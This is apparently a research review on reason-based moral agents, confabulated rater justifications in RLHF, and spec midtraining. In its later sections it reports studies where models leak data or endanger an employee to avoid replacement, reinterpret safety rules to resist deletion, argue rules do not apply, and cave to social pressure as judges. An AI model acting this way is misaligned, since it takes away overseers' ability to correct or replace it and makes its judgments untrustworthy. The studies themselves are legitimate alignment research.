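Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses this standard example to point out that the promise still counts in favor of dinner, which helps explain why you feel you should apologize to your friend. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action in each situation a single reward. If saving the child earned 100 points and breaking the promise lost 1, the agent would learn from the total of 99. It would get the same total for a slightly less valuable rescue that broke no promise.

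Using several judges doesn't help if their verdicts are combined into one number. In AJAR, a framework that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) builds on, each judging agent assesses behavior by one moral value, and the framework merges the verdicts into a single reward.

### Default logic

In ordinary logic, a new fact never forces you to give up a conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, whatever else you learn. People, however, assume that a bird like Tweety flies and take it back when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Default logic models this with default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. The philosopher John Horty applied default logic to reasons for action.

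Horty's version consists of a set of facts, a set of rules and an ordering of the rules. A rule X → φ means that fact X is a reason for act φ, and δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ prevails if the two conflict.

Baum and colleagues apply this to a small grid world with two shores and a narrow bridge between them. The agent has to deliver a package to the far shore. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone off the bridge by walking into them. Two rules matter here:

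- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → wait
- δ₂: someone is drowning → rescue them

If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person, the agent can't do both, and it adds this to its facts.

The agent then considers each set of rules it might act on. A rule is binding relative to such a set if it meets three conditions.

1. It is triggered: its fact X follows from the known facts and the acts that the set requires.
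2. It is not conflicted: the facts and those acts do not rule out its own act φ.
3. It is not defeated: no triggered rule of higher rank requires an act that rules out φ.

A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty calls such a set a proper scenario. With two rules, there are only four sets to check.

| Set of rules | Binding rules, no ranking | Binding rules, rescue ranked higher |
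|---|---|---|
| None | Wait, rescue | Rescue |
| Wait | **Wait** | None |
| Rescue | **Rescue** | **Rescue** |
| Wait, rescue | None | None |

*The conflict on the bridge. Bold marks the acceptable sets, where the binding rules match the set.*

Without a ranking, the agent may accept either rule, so it picks one at random. Once rescue ranks higher, it may accept only the rescue rule. If the person on the bridge is not in the way, the agent can fulfill both duties, and both rules are binding regardless of their ranking.

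### From a duty to an action

The agent combines an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns to deliver the package, with a reasoning unit that works out the binding duties and a filter that blocks any action incompatible with them. Let T(φ) be the set of next actions that can begin to fulfill duty φ in the current situation. If the agent has accepted the set of rules S, the filter permits

$$\bigcap_{\delta \in S} T(\varphi_\delta),$$

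the actions that suit every duty in S. When this overlap is empty for two duties, they conflict. On the bridge, the rescue requires the agent to move down, while waiting permits every action except down. If the agent has accepted the waiting rule, the filter removes "down" and the learner picks whichever remaining action looks best for the delivery.

Dargasz found that a filter suits prohibitions better than tasks. In the thesis, a filter enforces the duty not to push people. When the duty to rescue applies, a separate neural network trained to pull people out of the water quickly takes control, and the agent ignores the package until everyone is out.

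### Learning the rules one correction at a time

The agent starts with no rules. A "moral judge" watches what it does and, when it misses a duty, gives it that duty and the fact that grounds it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks that rule above the ones it was acting on.

| Situation | What the agent does | Correction | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|---|
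| Someone is drowning, the bridge is empty | Carries on with its delivery | It should have rescued them, because they were drowning | Drowning → rescue |
| Someone is on the bridge, nobody is drowning | Walks into them | It should have waited, because they were on the bridge | On the bridge → wait |
| Both, and the duties conflict | Picks a rule at random and waits | It should have rescued the drowning person, because they were drowning | Rescue ranks above wait |
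| The same conflict again | Goes to the rescue | None | No change |

In the last round, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule, but the agent still stores the waiting rule. That rule applies again as soon as nobody is drowning, without any further training.

A reward function could produce the same behavior with a large penalty for letting someone drown and a small one for pushing. But after training, nobody could find the reason against pushing in the network and rank it differently. In a reason-based agent, a person can read the rules and see which ones led to an action.

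This design easily handles the confidential source, one of the two exceptions in the earlier summaries example, because a rule that protects sources outranks the rule that favors accuracy. In the other exception, the parody, no rule outranks accuracy, so someone would have to write the exception into the accuracy rule's condition.

### Corrections that contradict each other

The third correction in the table overrules a random choice. A correction can't reverse a ranking that the agent has already stored, because the published algorithm only adds rankings. Suppose the judge changes their mind and now wants the agent to wait. The agent adds "wait ranks above rescue" but keeps "rescue ranks above wait". By Horty's definitions, each rule then defeats the other, so in a conflict neither binds and the agent returns to its delivery. More corrections can't fix this, because the update ranks the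 reported rule only above rules the agent was acting on, and the agent is now acting on none.

Even a consistent judge could cause the problem. Suppose the judge thinks waiting should outrank rescuing, and the agent so far knows only the waiting rule. Someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning, but the duties don't yet conflict. When the judge reports the missed rescue, the agent stores the rescue rule and ranks it above waiting, although nobody has compared the two. When the duties first conflict, the judge's correction contradicts this accidental ranking.

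Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback and leave the problem to future work. Their algorithm has no step for removing a mistaken rule or ranking. A developer could delete one by hand, which most of the earlier methods don't allow.

### What the implementation tested

All the feedback in Dargasz's experiments came from a program that consistently applied the two rules and the ranking of rescue above not pushing, all coded by hand. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can recover a small set of rules from a program that already has them. Baum and colleagues argue that correcting someone and giving a reason comes naturally to people. That is plausible, but neither study asked anyone to do it, so there are no figures for how long it takes or how often people would agree.

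The main test used a 7-by-7 grid with one bridge. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the far shore to a spot where they always fell in. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking. Dargasz compared it with an agent trained only on rewards, where the weight on the moral rewards was calculated to guarantee that the best policy would put them first.

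| Agent and test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Conflicts detected | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, main test | 631 | 631 | 44 | 44 |
| Rewards, main test | 874 | 874 | n/a | 0 |
| Rules, 10% chance of drowning at each step | 1,000 | 761 | 1,000 | 456 |
| Rules, 30% chance of drowning at each step | 1,000 | 413 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Rules, 9 by 9 grid with three bridges | 577 | 568 | 40 | 40 |

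*From Dargasz, with 1,000 episodes per test. Every episode in the two tests with random drowning began in the conflict on the bridge, and a collision there pushed the person off half the time.*

In the main test, the reason-based agent pushed people only when it detected a conflict, as the ranking required. But the agent trained on rewards got better results, rescuing everyone and pushing nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the second person would fall in, and went there to wait.

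Dargasz calls this overfitting, because a real river would not have a fixed drowning time or a known spot where people fall in. A judge who doesn't know how long the person can stay afloat has good reason to tell the agent to hurry. This is a fair reply, but Dargasz grants that training on varied drowning times might also fix the overfitting. The thesis doesn't test this, because the reward method in the comparison can't handle random worlds.

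The agent with rules overfits too, in the networks that carry out its duties. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, it made 99 rescues in 396 episodes, because its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. Retraining that one network fixed the problem, whereas the agent trained on rewards had to be retrained from scratch. In another test, Dargasz moved a person who stood still from one bridge to the other. The network that predicts collisions had not been trained on examples with a person there. In 438 of 1,000 episodes, the agent pushed the person off without detecting a conflict, so its rule against pushing did not stop it.

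### Where the facts and the duties get their meaning

The simulation gives the agent a list of which morally relevant facts are true, so the agent never has to work out from a camera image whether someone is drowning or just swimming. The judge can cite only facts on this list. The 2024 design also assumes it is already known which sequences of actions fulfill each duty. Baum and colleagues describe learning these sequences as a challenge for later work.

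Dargasz's agent learned what its duties required from hand-written reward functions, and its understanding came to differ from the judge's. The judge took the duty not to push people to mean staying off the bridge while anyone was on it. The agent was penalized only for actual pushes, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped short of a collision. The judge kept sending the agent a reason it already had, and the agent ignored it. Dargasz suggests also learning the reward from the judge's feedback, but this would bring back the reward models whose limits motivated the use of reasons.

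### Conflicts that a fixed ranking can't settle

The ranking does not account for probabilities. With a 30 percent chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed more people than it rescued, and it would have behaved the same way at 90 percent. Dargasz considers this a serious limitation and describes two untested remedies.

One remedy uses a richer version of Horty's logic, in which rules can set the ranking of other rules. Not pushing anyone ranks above rescue if the agent can avoid pushing and still have a good enough chance of a rescue; otherwise rescue ranks higher. Dargasz argues that deciding what chance is good enough is a moral choice for the judge rather than the programmer. The other remedy is to state the duty to rescue more carefully. "Rescue people as fast as possible" conflicts with waiting on the bridge, but "rescue people before they drown" may not. An agent could hold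 both versions and rank not pushing between them.

The design also ranks single rules, whereas the weighing relation in Dietrich and List's model ranks combinations of reasons. Two minor reasons might together outweigh a major one, but the agent could learn this only by adding a separate rule for the pair.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of agents and shows what can happen when the ranking has a gap. Its example is a therapy chatbot with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The chatbot keeps this private, and an overseer tells it that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. This correction adds a rule to report harm and ranks it above privacy. Next time, the patient also asks the chatbot not to intervene.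 A rule to respect patients' wishes now conflicts with the rule to report harm, and the two are unranked. GRACE passes the choice to the underlying language model, which can weigh the actual risk. This is more sensible than choosing at random, but the model then makes the hardest decision, and nobody can read its reasons.

Someone must also choose the judge. Dargasz thinks no individual or group should be able to impose its moral views on the agent, and worries that relying on public opinion would make whatever is popular count as right. Dargasz suggests public deliberation, advice from ethicists and an initial set of widely accepted reasons, but admits that these don't settle who should judge.

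### Two rules are easy to search

The 9 by 9 grid is some evidence that the approach can scale, since the reward method's calculation ran past a two-hour limit there. But that grid still had only two rules. Baum and colleagues check every possible set of rules, so each new rule doubles the work. Two rules give 4 sets, and 20 give more than a million. A better search could avoid much of this work, but collecting consistent rankings for all those rules might be harder. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept versions of GRACE, one for language models, but list studies with human overseers as future work.

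### Does the agent grasp its reasons?

Knoks and Slavkovik write that reasons explain why someone ought to act, justify the act, and guide the person who acts. The stored rules clearly guide the agent, because changing the ranking changes what it does. They also give the true reason it went to the rescue, whereas RDPO doesn't guarantee that its explanations are true.

Justification depends on whether the rules are good, which the agent can't assess. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. If a judge reported eye color as the reason, the agent would store it just as it would store the fact that people are dying.

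They also distinguish between asking why it is right to donate, which can be answered by saying that people are dying, and asking why that is a reason to donate. Answering the second question requires a moral theory, perhaps about consequences or human dignity, and the agent can answer only questions of the first kind. Dargasz illustrates this limitation with an agent whose only rescue rule is to save people before they drown. It would ignore someone who is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, whereas a person who understood the point of the rule would help anyway. Developers hope to teach this kind of understanding when they train language models on documents that explain their rules.

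## Do raters' written reasons explain their choices? The choice blindness experiment

The moral judge in Dargasz's simulation was a program, so the reason it gave was always the rule it had just applied. Human raters choose an answer and then write a reason, with no record of how they chose. If they work out the reason only after choosing, a system may learn from something that played no part in the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by asking raters to justify answers they had rejected.

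### Fifty raters and 200 swaps

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public set of comparisons and picked the better answer in each pair. For ten of the pairs, raters then saw a new page with a single answer, presented as the one they had picked, and were asked why they had picked it. In four of those ten cases, it was actually the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and left out the other answer, so raters could catch the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

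Raters objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials. In the other 182 (91 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 86.2 to 94.2), they justified the swapped choice without pointing out the mistake. Psychologists call this choice blindness. These justifications were about as long as those for the raters' real choices and took about as long to write.

One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star." A rater chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other answer instead, which describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as specific and accurate, and cited the part about brightness. RLBFF's extraction step could have turned that comment into "accuracy of information: yes", with a supporting quotation, even though the answer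 wrongly identifies the devil as a planet.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the answer the rater had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

*From Wu. Language models did the sorting, followed by a manual check.*

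Only the 42 justifications in the third row clearly misreport the choice. One rater, for example, praised a clear list of steps that their chosen answer didn't contain. In the 69 justifications in the second row, which make up 62 percent of the 111 specific enough to trace, raters described their real choice while a different answer was on the screen. They had probably settled on a reason while choosing and typed it without rereading. The 91 percent figure therefore measures how often raters missed the swap, and the rate of invented reasons could be much lower.

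### Earlier studies of invented reasons

Psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had 120 people choose the more attractive of two faces, then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 percent of 354 trials. When they didn't notice, the reasons they gave were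 as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, while others cited features of the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Giving reasons can also change a preference. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analyzed why they liked or disliked some strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just rated them.

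### How much a fluent justification proves

Suppose a developer believes that 70 percent of raters' justifications give the real reason for the choice, and then reads a long and confident one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{fluent})}{P(\text{invented} \mid \text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{invented})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{invented})}.$$

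If people write just as fluently when they invent a reason, the last fraction is 1 and the developer should keep their estimate at 70 percent. The choice blindness studies suggest that the fraction is close to 1. Fluency is therefore no evidence that a reason is real, but this doesn't justify lowering the 70 percent either. A rater who invents a reason by rereading the chosen answer may still name the merit that originally attracted them.

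To find out how often people's stated reasons are the real ones, researchers have to compare them with the choices. Morris and colleagues did this for choices of homes and films, and most people's reports were fairly accurate. But those people were summing up many similar choices, whereas Wu's raters had to explain single choices between unfamiliar texts. People may know what they generally value without knowing what decided a particular choice. The stockings study fits this reading, since a shopper could accurately report looking for good quality and still not know why the last pair seemed best. The philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical interpretations of the stockings study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

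Many of Wu's raters may also have had no strong reason for their original choice, and so little to remember. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. If most pairs were nearly tied, a rater could defend the other answer without abandoning a strong preference. Johansson and colleagues found that people missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones, but dissimilar faces can still be equally attractive, so this result doesn't rule out near ties.

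The exact percentages are uncertain because only 50 people took part. The confidence interval treats the 200 trials as independent, but 11 people made all 18 objections, so the interval should be a little wider. This uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, since even a rate of 80 percent would be striking. It matters more for the split between the second and third rows of the table, which also depends on how the language models read some short and ambiguous comments.

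Nine other raters never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, who sees only what raters write. Wu is right that the data look the same, but confabulation means sincerely giving a false account. A rater who suspects a glitch and fills in the box anyway, out of politeness or to get paid, is not confabulating.

The lack of a side-by-side view is probably the most important limit on applying the result elsewhere. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. A rater who can still see both would more easily spot a swap and could check that a stated merit applies to only one of them. The raters for HelpSteer3 also wrote a critique of each answer, which requires closer reading than a click, so we can't assume that 91 percent of swaps would go unnoticed among them too.

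### Model judges and flipped labels

Language models used in place of raters have a version of the same problem. Wu had 15 models compare two answers and explain their choice, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. Their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, so they could check the claim by rereading it. When the first reply contained the choice without the reasoning, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still caught nearly every error. Social pressure had a much larger effect than misinformation. When told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model switched 91 percent of the time. These are all older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

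In a third experiment, Wu flipped some of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on it. For the smaller of two models, flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.9 points, and flipping 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16 percent of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger. As more labels were flipped, the correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30 percent.

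These results are a good reason not to rely on held-out accuracy alone, but they have little to do with choice blindness. In ordinary annotation, the rater's click goes into the dataset before anyone asks for a reason, and no one swaps it. Raters' failure to notice a swap casts doubt on their written reasons but doesn't make their labels wrong, and Wu did not train any model on the reasons.

### When the preference itself won't hold still

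A reason can't explain a preference the rater doesn't have. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two public datasets. In one, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

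These are extreme examples. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 percent of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, and 17 percent differed by more than 30.

The researchers also tested how much inconsistent raters affect the majority's verdict. They called a rater inconsistent if their scores within one type of harm varied a lot compared with random sets of their own scores. They simulated panels of five raters and recorded whether most of the panel scored each request as harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6 percent of requests.

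The detailed results suggest a smaller effect than 18.6 percent. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts in PluriHarms, and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6 percent appears to come from adding the two counts together. Removing the less consistent half would by itself flip about 11 percent of verdicts. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since verdicts on borderline requests will change with almost any change of panel.

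It is also unclear whether the consistent raters were better. Requests about the same type of harm can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who distinguishes mild cases from grave ones will give more varied scores. The consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only their ratings would make a dataset stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

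Even imperfect written reasons could be useful here. One rater scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. If the rater had written "balanced" the first time and "evasive" the second, a developer could tell that the rater had applied two competing standards, whereas the scores alone look like carelessness.

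### Which raters need to be right about themselves

Whether an invented reason does any harm depends on what a model's designers want from the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative group whose decision the designers should follow even if they disagree.

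Confabulation has different consequences in each role, though Coyne doesn't discuss it. A rater might prefer a summary because its length makes it look thorough, but sincerely write "because it is accurate."

| Role | A question Coyne assigns to it | What happens if the stated reason is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers can compare the reason with their own standard and overrule it |
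| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | An expert can check the claim |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | The developer gets a false picture of what people care about |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election? | The chatbot follows a principle that nobody decided on |

In the first two rows, an invented reason can still be a good one. If the designers want accuracy and the summary is accurate, a system that changes its weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0) does what they want, whatever caused the rater's choice. A false reason is still a problem, as the "morning star" comment shows, but someone can find the error without knowing what the rater was thinking.

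In the last two rows, there is nothing outside the raters to check their explanations against. If thousands of them choose long answers but write about accuracy, a developer who believes the explanations will conclude that people don't care about length, while one who studies the choices will conclude that they do. This problem applies to Meta's Community Alignment dataset, whose raters followed their own values, whereas NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer3 mostly applied the company's standard.

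People in choice blindness studies will stand by either answer, so a principle that raters endorse in a text box after a quick choice is a weak mandate for what the system should do. This is a problem even if raters with authority can set a principle such as accuracy without describing their motives correctly, much as an edit in Weights to Words can be a resolution. Defending a choice can also create the preference. Wu cites experiments in which people later favored the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and others in which reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

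People seem to notice swaps more often when they care about the question. In studies of moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps right away, far more than with faces or chatbot answers. Invented reasons may therefore be less common on the questions for which Coyne recommends giving raters authority.

Raters often don't know whether they are meant to apply company policy, judge the facts or express their own values. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to their own preferences, but as Coyne notes, some of their instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, which a rater could interpret in any of these three ways. Raters who interpreted the instructions differently would be giving reasons for different kinds of judgment, so pooling their reasons would make little sense even if every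 one was sincere and correct. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks, each with instructions and quality checks suited to one role. For instance, agreement between raters is a sensible check on judgments of fact but a poor one on values, where people may legitimately differ.

### Asking for the reason first

Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. The idea is appealing because a criterion stated in advance can't be an excuse for a choice the rater has already made. Stating the criterion first might also get raters to apply it.

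The closest evidence comes from the jam study, and it is mixed. Students tasted five jams and rated how much they liked each one, half of them after writing down reasons. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. Wilson and Schooler found a similar effect when 243 students chose college courses. Students who analyzed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion, and so did students who evaluated every course on every attribute, much as a rater does with a scoring rubric.

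Their explanation is that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their preference on those. Similarly, raters who have to name a criterion for a preference dataset may choose accuracy or clarity because these are easy to name, and overlook a tone they would otherwise have disliked.

However, The MIT Press Reader reports that the students' reasons closely matched their own later ratings. Asking for reasons before ratings may therefore produce reasons that explain the choices, which a method like ReCouPLe needs, but the choices may differ from those people would have made unprompted. The match could also be partly due to students trying to look consistent, if they thought the researchers would check. Most of them wrote about all five jams after tasting the last one, so some may not have remembered the earlier jams well. Five students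 who wrote about each jam right after tasting it agreed better with the experts, but five is too few to draw a conclusion from.

A changed preference isn't necessarily worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but argue that the change can have bad consequences. Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for judging students' preferences among jams.

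Requiring a reason worked better in McDonnell's study of search results, where workers who had to supply a supporting excerpt gave more accurate verdicts. The standard for relevance is fairly public, and the words that justify a verdict are on the page. This suggests that whether raters give the reason or the choice first should depend on which of Coyne's roles they fill. Raters who apply the designers' standard or check facts should probably name the criterion first, because their task needs a sound reason more than a spontaneous choice. When the developer wants to know what people like, it is safer to record the choice first and treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

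Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5 percent of a 10,000-item job adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. This catches raters whose verdicts drift, but a rater who always prefers the longer answer and always writes "because it is accurate" would pass. To catch her, a developer could run a separation test with a pair in which the more accurate answer is shorter. If she picks the longer answer again, the developer can show her that her choice conflicts with her stated reason and ask which one she wants to keep.

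## Reasons written by developers: Model Spec Midtraining and Teaching Claude Why

A developer can spend months on its reasons, while a rater usually has a few minutes to explain a choice. The developer writes its reasons down once, in a model spec, a document that describes how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's spec as a formal framework for model behavior, and Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. Confabulation is less of a concern with specs than with raters' explanations, because a spec describes what the developer wants rather than why someone picked an answer.

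Developers usually teach a spec by training the model on conversations in which an assistant follows it. Like comparisons, these examples show what to do but not why. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program published two studies in which they also trained models on the reasons.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from ordinary text, and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on machine-written documents that discuss the spec. These include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The hope is that a model already familiar with the reasons will treat the later examples as instances of those reasons.

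### Two reasons for the same taste in cheese

Li and colleagues first tried this on conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. As with the accurate and long summaries, the examples don't show which explanation is right.

The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations. When asked about art, transportation and fashion, the first model preferred the more affordable items. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must come from the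 documents. The Decoder adds that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

A model that has read a great many documents about American values might become more pro-American without any help from the cheese, though. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone had a weaker effect than documents and cheese conversations together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured the interaction between the two. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the interaction is

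$$\big[T(\text{documents, cheese}) - T(\text{cheese})\big] - \big[T(\text{documents}) - T(\text{neither})\big].$$

Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 50 to 60 percent in a model that never sees the cheese conversations, and from 50 to 75 percent in a model that does. The first model gains 10 points just by taking on a value it read about. The interaction is the extra 15 points that the second model gains, which show that the stated reason changed what it learned from the examples.

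| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **0.160** |
| Gemma | **0.115** | **0.043** |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **0.199** | 0.010 |
| Granite | **0.084** | **0.062** |

*Interactions from Baines and colleagues, with one training run per condition. Bold marks those whose 95 percent interval excludes zero.*

Only Gemma and Granite show the effect for both values, and Gemma's second figure is marginal. In OLMo, the interaction for pro-American values is positive only because the cheese conversations made the model trained on the America documents less pro-American by a smaller amount than they did the model not trained on them. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size. They lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their experiment only approximately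 matches the first.

### An email agent that learns it may be replaced

The main experiment tested whether a model would cause harm to avoid being replaced. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single chat exchanges, with no email account or tools.

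Their main baseline was deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. A model is given the spec in its prompt and reasons about it before answering each request. The developers then remove the spec from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and the answer. The baseline also gives the model reasons, but only as they apply to particular requests. Li and colleagues adapted only the method's supervised fine-tuning stage.

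| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

*Rate of harmful actions, from Li and colleagues.*

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, except that the gap for Qwen3 was smaller (10.7 percent with the documents and 14.0 percent without). Most of that model's improvement came from training on examples with reasoning.

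The baseline also catches up as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents needed between 10 and 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. But with the most examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both results were close to zero, so the test was then too easy to show which method was better.

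The test put the models in a new situation, but the spec deals directly with its subject, self-preservation. Li and colleagues also trained the models on the documents after chat training. One of the researchers explains in the comments on *model spec midtraining*, a forum version of the post, that this is not the intended order and that they wanted to see whether the method helps models already in production.

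### Five rules, explained or expanded

Both experiments compare a model trained on text about a spec with one that was not, so the benefit could come from the rules rather than the reasons. To separate the two, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they require. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third replaced these explanations with many subrules for each rule, which made it as long as the second. All three specs had the same amount of training text.

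Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how well they prevented policy misuse, the researchers' term for a model reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In The Decoder's example, a model describes its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule forbids.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
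|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

*From Li and colleagues.*

This is the best evidence in the study that reasons do something that further instructions don't. A reason plausibly limits how broadly a model can interpret a rule. If the point of avoiding irreversible actions is to let people correct mistakes, the rule gives a model no grounds for stopping its owners from replacing it. A subrule can also rule out that interpretation, but only if its author anticipated it. The agent with stored and ranked rules had a similar weakness, because it could not identify a rule's purpose.

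A later study found no such advantage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. These rules differed from the earlier study's and included loyalty to America, avoiding harm and not gaming evaluations. The first constitution gave no reasons for the rules, and the second told the model to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America; for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The three models differed little on tests of honesty, harmful behavior and ability.

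The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All three learned to do so, and they were about equally likely to argue that a rule didn't apply. In one kind of training, such arguments preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same rewards. Knowing the rules let the models argue that the rules didn't apply, and the stated motive didn't prevent this.

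The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of reasons. "America needs the world's trust" is a motive for avoiding harm, but it hardly helps anyone decide whether a particular request is harmful. Li and colleagues' explanations covered the kinds of thinking that lead an agent astray. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each constitution only once, into one fairly small model, and they rewarded the model for misbehaving, a pressure the earlier study didn't apply.

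Their result also shows that models readily adopt weak reasons. When asked to explain its choices, the model with the America-based constitution cited American outcomes, and the one with assigned rules cited its constitution. In the cheese experiment, training also instilled both explanations, although the researchers had made them up to fit the same preferences. This kind of training teaches a model the reason given in the documents without checking whether it is sound.

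### Refusing to cheat, and explaining the refusal

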